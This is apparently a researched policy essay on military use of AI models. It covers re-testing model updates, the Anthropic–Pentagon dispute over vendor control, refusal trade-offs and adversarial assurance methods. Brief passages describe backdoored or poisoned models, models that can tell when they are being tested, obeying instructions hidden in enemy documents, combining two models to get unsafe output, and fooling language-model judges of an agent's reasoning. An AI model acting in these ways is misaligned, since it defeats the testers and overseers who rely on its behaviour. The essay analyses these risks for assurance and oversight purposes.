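- On March 4 the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to make the product faster. It reversed this on April 7.
- On March 26 it released a change that should have cleared the model's old reasoning once, when someone resumed an idle session. A bug cleared it at every later turn, so Claude forgot why it had made earlier decisions. Anthropic fixed this on April 10.
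- On April 16 it added an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had found no problem, but one test in a broader set later showed a 3% drop. Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

The company's direct API was unaffected throughout. Two customers could therefore have used the same weights on the same day and gotten different results. A contract that pinned only the weights would have allowed all three changes.

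In both of Anthropic's cases, users noticed the problem before the company's tests detected it. A vendor with millions of customers can rely on this to some extent, but a targeting cell with 50 analysts on a classified network has far fewer people to notice problems, and they may not be allowed to describe what went wrong.

### The cost of re-testing

Suppose an analyst checks 100 of a model's answers a day. If accuracy falls from 95% to 94%, the average number of errors rises from five a day to six. The count already varies by about two from day to day, so nobody is likely to notice, but at 1,000 targets a day the same fall means ten more mistakes.

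A tester can calculate how many items it takes to detect a fall. If each version answers its own set of independent items, the number for each version is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the old accuracy and p₂ is the new one. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. The formula is a simple case of the one in Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024).

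| Fall in accuracy | Items needed for each version |
|---|---|
| 95% to 90% | 430 |
| 95% to 92% | 1,060 |
| 95% to 94% | 8,155 |

Detecting a small fall in performance takes many test items, because halving the size of the fall roughly quadruples the number needed. The items must also be independent, so ten frames of the same parked tank don't count as ten items.

Testers need far fewer items if they give both versions the same ones, because only the items that one version gets right and the other gets wrong affect the comparison. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends this as an easy improvement to almost any comparison. Detecting the one-point fall takes about 2,350 shared items if the two versions differ on 3% of them, and about 5,500 if they differ on 7%. Both rates are plausible, because Chen and colleagues found that even a single version changed its answer on 2.8%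 or 7.0% of repeated questions, depending on the model.

#### Fitting the tests into 30 days

A military uses one model for many missions, and good results on one can hide a decline on another. In Kaplan's experiment, an overall score would not have shown a change concentrated in a few kinds of behaviour. Testing 20 missions with 2,350 items each, shared by both versions of the model, would take 47,000 items. At a minute per item, five people could grade the new version's answers in about four weeks. If each version had separate items, grading in the same time would take 17 people.

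A department the size of the Pentagon could manage that, and software could grade some of the answers in hours. A 30-day deadline therefore leaves enough time to check average accuracy, provided the test sets already exist. Building them is harder, because someone has to write or collect 47,000 realistic items, establish the right answers, and keep them out of the vendor's training data.

The figures are also a little optimistic. Across 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% even if nothing has changed, and correcting for that nearly doubles the number of items needed. A test with an 80% chance of detecting a real fall will still miss one in five. The figures also don't account for adversaries. Attacks that failed against the old version are weak evidence about the new one, so people have to attack the new version afresh, which is much harder to speed up than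 grading.

Eight companies are now authorised on the Pentagon's most secret networks. If each released a model every three months, the testers would receive a new one about every 11 days.

### The American policy of rapid updates

The 30-day figure comes from a memorandum of January 9, 2026, in which the Department of War (2026), as the current administration calls the Defense Department, set out its AI strategy. The memorandum instructs the department's AI office to arrange a delivery schedule that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days" of public release. Kane and Chaudhry summarise this as a requirement to adopt new models within 30 days. The memorandum's wording is slightly weaker, requiring only that the department be able to deploy them that fast. But it also makes this speed a primary criterion for buying models, which puts a vendor that wants longer to test at a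 disadvantage.

The memorandum lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to rapid fielding. It creates the Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said, in remarks published by Air University, that the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

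The strategy describes military AI as a race that the side with the faster learning cycle will win, and argues that troops shouldn't have to use models that are months or years old. It calls for collecting feedback within days and sending out updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". It also calls for modular systems, so that a program can replace one component without rebuilding the rest. This would make it easier to go back to an old model as well as to install a new one.

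*GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports that in September the Pentagon's top AI officer called unilateral disarmament "the wrong approach". The officer was responding to calls to slow AI development, which is a different proposal from testing an update before two million people use it.

#### Memorandum 11

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a broader policy, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It also calls for the most advanced models "without delay" and gives agencies 120 days to revise their buying procedures. Kane and Chaudhry write that it mandates deployment within a month, but the public text has no such deadline.

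The memorandum is stricter about updates than the January strategy. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can "materially modify" a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This contradicts the commercial assumption that the vendor manages updates. The memorandum also forbids systems that vendors can disable, but that ban raises separate questions about control.

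The memorandum doesn't define "materially", so it is unclear which updates need approval. New weights would surely qualify. It is less clear whether a one-line instruction to write shorter answers would, although that line made Claude Code worse. If every such edit needs approval, officials will have to review many trivial changes, which may delay urgent repairs. If only new weights need approval, the rule would have allowed all three of the Claude Code faults. Defining a material change by its effect on test results would be more sensible, but then somebody would have to test each update to find out whether it needs approval.

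The memorandum orders some of the necessary work. It gives the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies until early October to submit standard testing methods, and it calls for an AI test range if Congress provides the money.

#### Objections to the policy

Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes Memorandum 11 as a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) criticizes the memorandum mainly on privacy and civil liberties grounds. Kane and Chaudhry think the Pentagon lacks the people to carry out the policy, which is the criticism most relevant to updates.

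The memorandum makes assurance one of its four pillars but doesn't assign it to a particular office or fund it. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Office started to build clearer testing processes in spring 2026, then lost staff to a resignation programme and a return-to-office order. Hegseth had already cut the operational test office's staff by about half in May 2025, and that office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. Congress authorised a testing sandbox and a cross-departmental evaluation team, but the Pentagon missed the deadlines for both. The Pentagon relies largely on the vendors' own benchmarks.

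If that is right, the approval in Memorandum 11 could become a formality. An official can sign off on an update within 30 days without any independent evidence about it.

Kane and Chaudhry are just as critical of slowness. Certifying that a system is secure enough for a government network can take 12 to 18 months. If a vendor releases a model every three months, the certified version is four to six releases old by the time anyone may use it. ChatGPT was also late to GenAI.mil. Kelley and Konkel (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* that it was due in early July, but it arrived on August 31. But this was the first approval of a new product, which should take longer than approving an update.

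One proposal is to separate security certification from the evaluation of what a model can do. Certification would become fast and provisional, with continuous monitoring, while each new version would still have to pass through an independent capability evaluation. This seems the best available compromise, though both checks could miss a flaw such as obeying instructions hidden in an enemy document.

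### The risks of a frozen model

A commander might respond to these incidents by pinning a model that works. The deployed model would then remain the one that was tested, but the enemy could keep changing.

A model pinned to one version gives attackers a fixed target. An attack that took six months to find will keep working until the defenders change something, and attackers can find more in the meantime. The vendor may fix the flaw in its public product, which protects the public but can also show attackers what was wrong with the pinned version. Updating the pinned model may not remove every weakness, since attacks often transfer between models, but attackers will at least have to check whether their attacks still work.

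Old models also miss things that new ones catch. While investigating the Claude Code bug, Anthropic gave the faulty code to two versions of its model. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had the full context, and Opus 4.6 didn't. This is a single case, but a military that used Opus 4.6 to check its software would have missed the bug.

Evidence about a frozen model can still go out of date. Maven's desert-trained algorithms became unreliable in Ukrainian snow without any update, and they needed an update to recover.

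How long an army keeps a model version before updating should therefore depend on the mission. Someone who uses GenAI.mil to draft a supply request loses little if an update makes the model slightly worse, so frequent updates make sense for that work. Kane and Chaudhry argue that a model with no demonstrated accuracy against human analysts should not be used in a targeting cell. For targeting, an army could keep using the tested version and run the new one on the same inputs, without acting on its answers, until it has enough results to compare the two.

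### Emergency patches and scheduled upgrades

Some updates can't wait for a comparison like that, but an example from ordinary software shows the danger of rushing them. At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike, whose security software runs on its customers' computers, sent out a faulty file that crashed Windows machines. It withdrew the file 78 minutes later, but by then every affected machine that had received it was at risk.

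CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two channels for the company's updates. New versions of the main program, including its machine-learning models, went through extensive testing and a staged release, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The second channel carried small files specifying which behaviour the program should look for, so that CrowdStrike could respond quickly to new threats. These files went out without staging, regardless of which version customers had chosen. Four earlier files of the same type had worked, but a bug in the automatic checker then let a faulty one through.

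CrowdStrike sent the faulty file as part of regular operations, to gather data on possible new attack techniques, and not as an emergency patch. A vendor with a fast update channel is tempted to use it for routine work. The company has since promised to stage releases of these files too and to give customers more control over them. An army that pins a model's weights but lets the vendor push new filter rules overnight has the same gap in its control over updates.

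The two kinds of update need different rules:

| | Emergency patch | Scheduled upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | A known attack or fault is doing harm now | Better or cheaper performance |
| What should change | As little as possible, such as one filter rule | Anything, including the weights |
| Tests before release | The fault itself and a short set of essential tasks | A full re-test for each mission |
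| Cost of waiting | The harm continues | Users keep a model that already works |

Suppose an enemy uses a known trick to corrupt two intelligence summaries a day, and fully testing a patch takes ten days. Waiting for the tests would leave 20 summaries corrupted. If releasing the patch immediately has a 2% chance of ruining 100 summaries a day for two days before anyone notices, the expected loss is 0.02 × 200 = 4 summaries, so immediate release is the better choice. Sending the patch to a tenth of the users first would reduce the worst case from 200 ruined summaries to about 20, if somebody is checking the results.

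The choice is harder if the model proposes targets, because 200 wrong targets in two days could be worse than 20 over ten days. A commander might do better to stop using the affected function until the tests are finished, if analysts can do the work without it until then.

Any patch has to be reversible. OpenAI needed about a day to restore the earlier version of GPT-4o across a service with a vast number of users. A unit that keeps the last approved version on its own computers could switch back much faster, even with its connection to the vendor jammed.

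## Who controls a model once the military depends on it

A unit that runs an approved model on its own computers can keep using it even if the vendor objects to the war, but a unit that reaches the model over the vendor's network could suddenly lose access. In March 2026 the Pentagon barred Anthropic's products, partly because it feared that the company could disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic challenged the ban in two courts and won in only one, with the judges disagreeing more about the law than about the technology.

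### Four kinds of control

A vendor may be able to change a model, switch it off, restrict its use by contract, or train it to refuse some requests. Which of these the vendor can do depends mostly on who runs the computers.

| Power | Hosted service, run by the vendor | Isolated copy, run by the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Change the model | At any time, perhaps without notice | Only by offering a new version, which the customer can decline |
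| Switch it off | Within minutes | No, though the vendor can stop supplying new versions |
| Restrict its use by contract | Yes, and the vendor can watch for breaches | Yes, but the vendor may never hear of a breach |
| Train it to refuse | Yes, and filters can block requests too | Yes, before delivery |

Refusal training still works on an isolated network because it is in the model's weights. A contract can forbid an officer from using a model for surveillance, but the model will still answer surveillance requests unless somebody has trained it to refuse them or added a filter to block them.

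Governments can also force a provider to shut down a hosted service. In June 2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic to shut down two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Techdirt's *Apparently The Real Reason Anthropic’s Models Are Offline* (2026). A foreign army that relied on either model would have lost access to it, even if the army had good relations with Anthropic.

An isolated copy can still have an off switch if someone built one in. Some commercial software stops working when its licence expires, so a buyer has to check for that. In a mixed arrangement, a cloud company or a contractor such as Palantir runs the model for the military. The vendor can then no longer turn the model off, but the company that runs the servers may be able to. Read literally, Memorandum 11's ban on systems that vendors can disable would rule out an ordinary hosted service.

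### What the Pentagon feared

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the history of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (August 27, 2026). The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, since March 2025. Anthropic's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but not lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

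On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. On March 3, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes. That designation lets the department exclude a supplier.

The technical argument came from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the official who was also negotiating with Anthropic. Michael warned that the company could disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also wrote that Claude could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the department would be running a black box that might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

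Michael pointed to an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Media reports in the court record identified the operation as the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael took the question as a sign that Anthropic might stop its software from working. But the company did nothing to stop the use, and before the designation its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Anthropic did not object to the use.

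Michael also said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call them when it needed an exception to one of the two limits. If so, the arrangement was poorly suited to urgent military decisions. But the limits were contractual, so an officer who couldn't reach Anthropic would have risked breaching the contract rather than losing access to the model.

The general worry about vendor control is reasonable even if the evidence about Anthropic was thin. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a vendor able to withhold, alter or put conditions on critical technology creates an operational risk, whether or not it intends sabotage. A commander planning an attack cares whether the model will work, whatever the vendor's motives.

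### Anthropic's sworn reply

Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public sector business, said in a sworn declaration that Anthropic hands the model to the department or its main contractor and has no further part in running it. Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down the deployed copy, or see what the department asks it. The copy doesn't change on its own. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model and offer it as a replacement. The department and outside cloud companies then test the replacement, and the department decides whether to approve it.

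The declaration also says that the commercial version of Claude has filters that can intervene when they detect harmful activity, while Claude Gov has a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic can't see the scores, and the monitor can't affect the model. Anthropic therefore has no technical means of enforcing its usage policy on the department.

These statements came from an interested party, but the department, which could examine its own systems, offered no evidence to contradict them. The department's position also changed. On March 17 Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from model updates. By the summer the department was arguing that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" new version, and that real-time access was not its "true concern".

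### What the two courts found

Lin set aside one designation on August 27. On September 25 a 2-1 majority upheld the other in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Both courts also ruled on free speech and fair procedure, where they again reached opposite results. On control of the model, they compare as follows:

| | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
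| Risk the statute covers | Sabotage or subversion by an "adversary" | Manipulation by "any person", whatever the motive |
| Deployed copies | Anthropic has no access, on undisputed evidence | The lack of a kill switch doesn't remove the risk |
| Future versions | The department tests them and controls their deployment | Anthropic shapes them through training, and the department needs them |
| Past refusals | The disease-control agency CDC was using the commercial model, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem | Restrictions had stopped government tasks more than once |

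Neither court found that Anthropic could switch off Claude during a battle. Bot Mutiny reports that when Anthropic said it had no kill switch, the majority replied that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Each new version comes with whatever restrictions Anthropic has trained into it.

Both accounts of future versions can be true. The department can reject a new version, but if it dislikes a restriction in every new version, its only alternative from Anthropic is an old model that attackers have had longer to study. This gives Anthropic leverage, but that leverage takes effect over months and the department can anticipate it, unlike the sudden shutdown that Michael first described.

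Lin noted that the department had no evidence that its tests would miss a harmful change, though it could have found some. Its testers give a model realistic prompts and compare the answers with a baseline, which should reveal an open refusal but could easily miss a backdoor with a secret trigger. Models that can tell when they are being tested are even harder to check, and the think tank CNAS reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 can do this. But these problems apply to any vendor, and the department conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other opaque model. Lin concluded that only the department's distrust set Anthropic apart, and that a supplier isn't a saboteur just because it is stubborn in a negotiation.

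*D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a trade group critical of the ruling, explains that the judges read "manipulate" as skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" as declining to allow it. On that reading, the definition depends on Anthropic's actions, whatever its motive, so the majority didn't need to find that Anthropic intended sabotage. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute she applied, so the two rulings are compatible.

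Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the words around "manipulate" in the statute, such as "sabotage", limited that word to deliberately subversive acts done by deception, which would exclude a company that openly enforces its contract. At the May hearing, she had said she saw no "evidence of maliciousness", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

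The majority's reading fits the technology better in one respect, because a well-meant restriction can stop a mission just as a malicious one can. But that reading could cover the whole industry, since any vendor that trains its model to refuse some requests shapes what the model will do. Anthropic differed from other vendors in refusing the contract term.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when the law's legislative history points the other way. The case was still open in November (Krumins and Ligon, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). On November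 20 Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because the court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Meanwhile the designation that the majority upheld remains in force.

### When a model refuses a lawful order

To a military user, a model's refusal to do a lawful task is a kind of failure, even if the model is capable of the task. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the CDC, and Anthropic worked with the agency and its contractors to fix the problem. Nobody at the CDC seems to have thought the company had acted maliciously or carelessly.

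Safety training for the public can easily be wrong for an army. A model should refuse a request if:

p × H > (1 − p) × B

Here p is the chance that the person asking means harm, H is the harm the answer would help them do, and B is the benefit of answering an honest user. Suppose someone asks how to bring down a bridge, and H is 1,000 times B. The model should then refuse if p is above about 0.1%. A public chatbot should therefore refuse if one in 100 people who ask this means harm, but a model for army engineers should answer the same question if only one in 10,000 of them does.

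Small refusal rates also add up when a model works as an agent. If it has a 1% chance of refusing at each step of a 50-step task, and the steps are independent, its chance of finishing without a refusal is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. An officer can rephrase a refused question, but an agent that stops at step 40 of a supply plan may leave only half the orders placed.

An open refusal at least lets the user ask another model or do the work by hand, which isn't possible when a confident wrong answer goes unnoticed. A refusal is most dangerous when there is no time for either alternative, as in air defence.

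#### What removing the limits would cost

Some limits on a model also benefit the military. The D.C. Circuit notes that Anthropic has blocked Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. Few soldiers have a lawful reason to ask for that help, though a laboratory working on antidotes might need some of the same knowledge. The limit also protects the military from misuse by disaffected staff or anyone who steals a password.

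Retraining a model to refuse less can also change its answers to unrelated questions, so the retrained version needs a full set of tests, like any new model. Those tests should include lawful requests it should answer and others it should decline, because a team that counts only refusals will prefer a model that agrees to everything.

Anthropic's two contractual limits are a different matter, because they don't make Claude refuse anything. Amodei told the department that they reflected the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He was describing the limits of what the models could do reliably, and a buyer should want to know when a system is unfit for a task. Anthropic also had moral and political reasons for the limits, which the department was entitled to reject. But a contract that allows all lawful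 uses doesn't make the model any more reliable at them. If the department overrules a vendor's warning, it needs its own evidence that the model is fit for the job.

### How hard Claude was to replace

Lawfare reported that in February 2026 Claude was the only model approved for the department's classified work, and an official told Axios that "we need them and we need them now". Hegseth told Anthropic the same month that he had many other vendors to choose from. Both statements could be true, because other vendors could be willing to sell models that still had to be approved for secret networks and built into Maven.

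Civilian agencies removed Claude faster than the Pentagon planned to, which suggests that the military depended on it more. The federal personnel office blocked it immediately, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models about a week after Trump's order. The Pentagon gave itself up to 180 days. When the war with Iran began the day after the order, Central Command was still using Claude for targeting.

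Replacing Claude also burdened contractors. Trade associations told Lin's court that terminated contracts had disrupted their members' work, and that some members needed to re-engineer products they sold to the government. The associations supported Anthropic, so they had reason to emphasise the damage. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, but that is weak evidence of how hard it would be to replace a model in a targeting system.

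The government also kept seeking Anthropic's help. Michael emailed Amodei on March 4, the day after the formal designation, to say that they were "very close" to a deal. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency had begun deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. Lin took this as evidence that officials didn't really believe the company was a saboteur. It also suggests they didn't consider the available substitutes good enough.

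Lin's injunction suspended one designation on March 26. The other stayed in force because the D.C. Circuit declined in April to pause it, Metz reported in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The 180 days ran out in early September. Little has emerged since then about how much of Claude the department has removed or whether the replacements work as well.

### Ways to depend less on a vendor

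#### Several vendors

The Pentagon has authorised eight vendors for its most secret networks. If three vendors each have a 5% chance of withdrawing in a given year and decide independently, the chance that all three withdraw that year is one in 8,000. But they may not decide independently. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic, and a scandal over a strike like the one in Minab could put pressure on every company at once.

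A contract with a second vendor provides a backup only if somebody has already tested that vendor's model on the mission, with the same tools and databases. Keeping two models ready roughly doubles the testing, and the department is already short of testers. The extra testing is probably worthwhile for a targeting cell, but an office that drafts letters can wait a week for a replacement.

#### Models with public weights

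An army that downloads a model's weights can run the model indefinitely, and nobody can switch it off remotely. The army can also retrain it to refuse fewer requests. But an enemy can download the same weights and practise attacks on them in private. In a small RAND experiment, attackers who had the model did only somewhat better than those who had to guess its design, so the extra risk may be modest.

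The origin of the weights is a bigger problem. Chinese models with public weights have overtaken American ones in downloads from the main repository, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*. Of the new models that developers derive from existing ones, over 40% are built on Alibaba's Qwen family alone. Whoever trains a model can hide a backdoor in it, so a department that fears a poisoned update from an American company can hardly accept weights from a Chinese one.

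#### Copies the government holds

According to Ramasamy, the department already had much of this protection because its copies of Claude ran beyond Anthropic's reach. The department could also buy the right to keep using a copy after the contract ends. The government would then need its own hardware and specialists, and the vendor would have to trust it to protect the weights from theft.

Holding its own copy of a model protects the military if the vendor suddenly withdraws access, but the copy soon becomes outdated. To improve it independently, the government would also need training data, training software and people who know how to use them. Vendors would charge a great deal for these, if they agreed to provide them at all. The cheaper plan is to keep the copy as a backup until a replacement passes its tests.

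#### Contract terms

A contract can require notice of every change, the customer's approval of each new version, and a period of continued service after a dispute. Amodei repeatedly offered to help move the department to another vendor. The contract could also limit how often the model may refuse tasks on a list of lawful ones, which would replace an argument about values with a refusal rate that testers can measure.

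These terms work only against a vendor that disagrees openly, because no contract can rule out secret sabotage. The department argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a model whatever its contract said, and Lin pointed out that, by that reasoning, signing wouldn't have spared Anthropic the designation. But the record of this dispute shows open disagreement and no evidence of sabotage, so better terms would have addressed most of what went wrong.

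Excluding a vendor is the most drastic remedy. The D.C. Circuit majority accepted it as "a clean break" that spared the department a slow inquiry into every use of Claude. Lin thought the department could have used its ordinary purchasing powers to stop buying from Anthropic. CCIA warns that the ruling creates uncertainty for technology companies that want to work with the military. If that kept them away, the department would depend on fewer vendors. There is no sign of this so far, as seven more companies joined the secret networks within two months of the designation.

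## Assurance methods that assume an adversary

An army needs evidence that a model will work while an enemy tries to make it fail, regardless of which company supplies the model. Commercial vendors already do some of the work needed to produce that evidence.

### Which commercial practices carry over

| Practice | Does it carry over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Regression tests, which repeat old tests on each new version | Yes | A fault that engineers have fixed can return in a later version, whoever the users are |
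| Logging | Yes | Investigators need a record of what the system received and did, especially if somebody may have tampered with it |
| Vulnerability reporting | Yes | The defender gains by hearing of a flaw before the enemy uses it |
| Fast patching | Yes, for narrow repairs | Each day of delay gives the enemy another day to use a known weakness |
| Red teaming | With changes | An enemy has more time than hired testers, can use physical tricks and adapts to each defence |
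| Monitoring | With changes | Customers complain about failures, but nobody reports a target that the system missed |
| Staged release | With changes | A vendor can let its first users absorb the failures, but in war those failures may kill people |
| One average score as the basis for fielding | No | The enemy can choose the conditions in which the system does worst |

Regression tests, logs, flaw reports and patches deal with particular faults. They are as useful against an adversary as against accidents, because they don't depend on estimates of how often a fault will occur. An average score is that kind of estimate, so a good score alone can't justify deploying a system.

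Even the practices that carry over need some adjustment. On an isolated network, the army has to keep the logs itself and store a copy where an intruder can't edit it. Its regression tests should include every attack that has worked, though passing them shows only that those attacks no longer work. Patches also take longer to reach everyone when each unit runs its own copy of the system. Civilian networks have a similar problem. In a November letter about AI and cybersecurity, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds warned that testing and installing patches across connected systems "can take weeks or months" (Greig and Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems*).

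Vendors usually stage a release by the number of users, but an army should stage it by what is at stake. It should first run the model silently alongside analysts, then let it suggest where to look, and only later let it influence a strike. Early stages let the enemy study the system before most units have it, a risk vendors seldom face. Running the model silently largely avoids this, since the enemy sees no change in what the army does.

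Red teaming needs a different purpose as well as different attackers. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of red teaming as a "qualitative approach" that can come before automated, quantitative evaluation. A red team can show that an attack exists, but its success rate doesn't predict how often an enemy will succeed. A buyer can't use these rates to rank two vendors unless both red teams measured the same thing.

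### The review of 240 testing practices

Military testers have always had to think about an enemy, so a buyer might hope their methods already fill these gaps. Richard and colleagues examined whether established methods can cope with AI agents used in command and control. They screened 26 documents, mostly directives, frameworks and advisory reports from the United States, Britain and NATO, and extracted 240 practices. They counted a practice if the document made clear what testers examine, when in the system's life they examine it, and against what criterion.

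The team asked what must be true of a system for each method's results to be valid. It used a dozen interviews with testers, buyers, AI evaluators and policy specialists to help interpret the documents. The team identified eight assumptions and concluded that agents weaken all of them. The examples in the table are adapted from the team's scenarios.

| Assumption | How an agent weakens it |
|---|---|
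| Testers can sort possible behaviour into classes and sample each one | Two transfers of troops look alike on paper, but one leaves the main attack without a screen |
| Testers can specify the inputs in advance | The agent chooses which sensors to query |
| The set of connected systems is fixed | An ally's system joins the network after certification |
| Repeated trials are independent samples of one stable process | Each step depends on the one before, so small differences grow |
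| Evidence stays valid until somebody declares a change | The agent's memory alters its behaviour while the version number stays the same |
| The objective stays fixed | The agent reorders priorities, and a misreading of the commander's intent looks just like a response to new intelligence |
| Tests of the parts are a reliable guide to the whole | Sound plans for supply, strikes and reconnaissance can each put the same troops in different places |
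| A human operator can step in | Recommendations arrive faster than an officer can check them, and approval becomes routine |

The problem with combining parts is especially serious against an adversary. In one experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, an attacker who used two models together obtained unsafe output 43% of the time, even though each model alone complied less than 3% of the time and would have passed a separate test.

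#### Claims that testers can still support

Richard and colleagues think that testers can support narrower claims if the methods for testing them mature. One is that an agent is fit for a single role in a stated context. Another is that testers can recognise a bad plan from the steps that led to it, even when the final answer looks fine. A third is that software checks every high-consequence action against written rules before it happens. Testers may also be able to show how much an agent's behaviour varies between runs.

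The claim about written rules is the most convincing one against an adversary. If the software blocks any order without an officer's signature, an enemy who fools the model would still have to fool the officer or break into the software.

Evaluations that grade an agent's steps are harder to trust. There are too many steps for people to read, so evaluators often use another language model as the judge. In one study that the review cites, researchers rewrote an agent's stated reasoning without changing its actions, and the judges' false-positive rates rose by up to 90%. An adversary who can influence what the agent writes may therefore be able to influence its grade. Richard and colleagues consider such judges better suited to exploration and triage than to certification.

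Measuring the variation between runs matters because that variation can be larger than the effect a tester wants to detect. For seven of ten recent designs for coordinating several agents, the reported effect was smaller than this variation.

Where tests can't supply evidence, the review recommends setting expiry conditions and making someone clearly responsible for the remaining uncertainty. An expiry condition is an event or date after which the old evidence no longer justifies using the system. To detect such an event, an army could keep an unchanged copy of the certified system, replay a sample of live inputs through it, and measure how far the system in the field has diverged.

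Under a change control plan, a medical regulator approves a limited range of modifications in advance. A military buyer and a vendor could likewise agree on a list of permitted changes before the first update, which would help settle which changes count as material under Memorandum 11.

#### Limits of the review

The review analyses documents and is not an experiment. Richard and colleagues mostly inferred the eight weaknesses from the properties of agents and the descriptions of methods, and many of the remedies they discuss come from preprints that nobody has validated in command and control. Classified programmes, or working practices that formal documents leave out, may have closed some of the gaps. The team found its interviewees through personal contacts, which is a reasonable way to reach a dozen experts but does not produce a representative sample.

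The team also didn't assess how to test human supervision, because that requires human-factors methods not covered in the documents it reviewed. This is a large omission, since governments routinely promise that a person will oversee these systems. The team explains why an operator's presence is weak evidence of oversight, and recommends recording how often operators reject the system's advice and why.

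### An assurance case for a vehicle detector

Richard and colleagues exclude ordinary image classifiers, which are easier to assure than agents because a detector with fixed weights has no memory and doesn't choose its own tools. A sound assurance case for one still takes a lot of work. Everything in the example below is invented.

An army wants software that spots military trucks in drone video. A sales brochure might say that it is 90% accurate. The assurance case makes a more limited claim:

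*Within its operating envelope, version 4.2 finds at least 85% of military trucks in plain view, and at least half of those that the stated adversary tries to hide. Without decoys, it raises no more than two false alerts per hour of flight. Analysts use its alerts only to decide where to look next.*

| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Operating envelope | Open farmland in one region, from April to October, in daylight and clear air, with one model of camera at 80 to 150 metres |
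| Adversary | A brigade with nets, paint, tarpaulins and plywood decoys, two months to prepare, and a stolen copy of the model. It has not altered the training data or broken into the drones |
| Field trial | The detector found trucks in plain view on 540 of 600 passes over 30 days, and raised 150 false alerts in 100 hours without decoys |
| Red teaming | Two teams worked separately for four weeks with the model's weights. Against the best method they found, the detector succeeded on 130 of 200 new passes over ten days |
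| Fallback | Analysts watch the video without the detector |
| Expiry | October 31, or earlier if any of the conditions described below occurs |
| Owner | Colonel Moreau, the brigade's intelligence chief, who can suspend the detector without asking the vendor or the commander |

#### The field trial

The detector found 90% of the trucks in plain view. If all 600 passes were independent, the lower limit at 95% confidence would be 88%. But the 20 passes on any one day have similar light and weather. If the correlation between passes on the same day is 0.1, testers have to divide the number of passes by:

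1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.9

The 600 passes then provide about as much information as 207 independent ones, and the lower limit falls to 86.6%, just enough to support the claim of 85%. With a correlation of 0.3, the limit would be 84.8%, too low to support the claim. Testing on more days would remedy this, because extra passes on the same days would add little.

A trial supports a claim about the operating envelope only if the trial site resembles the conditions in that envelope. An army that can't fly trials over the enemy's farmland has to find similar fields at home, with similar hedges, tractors and barns. No calculation can show that the resemblance is close enough, so somebody who knows the region has to make that argument and sign it.

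#### The red teams

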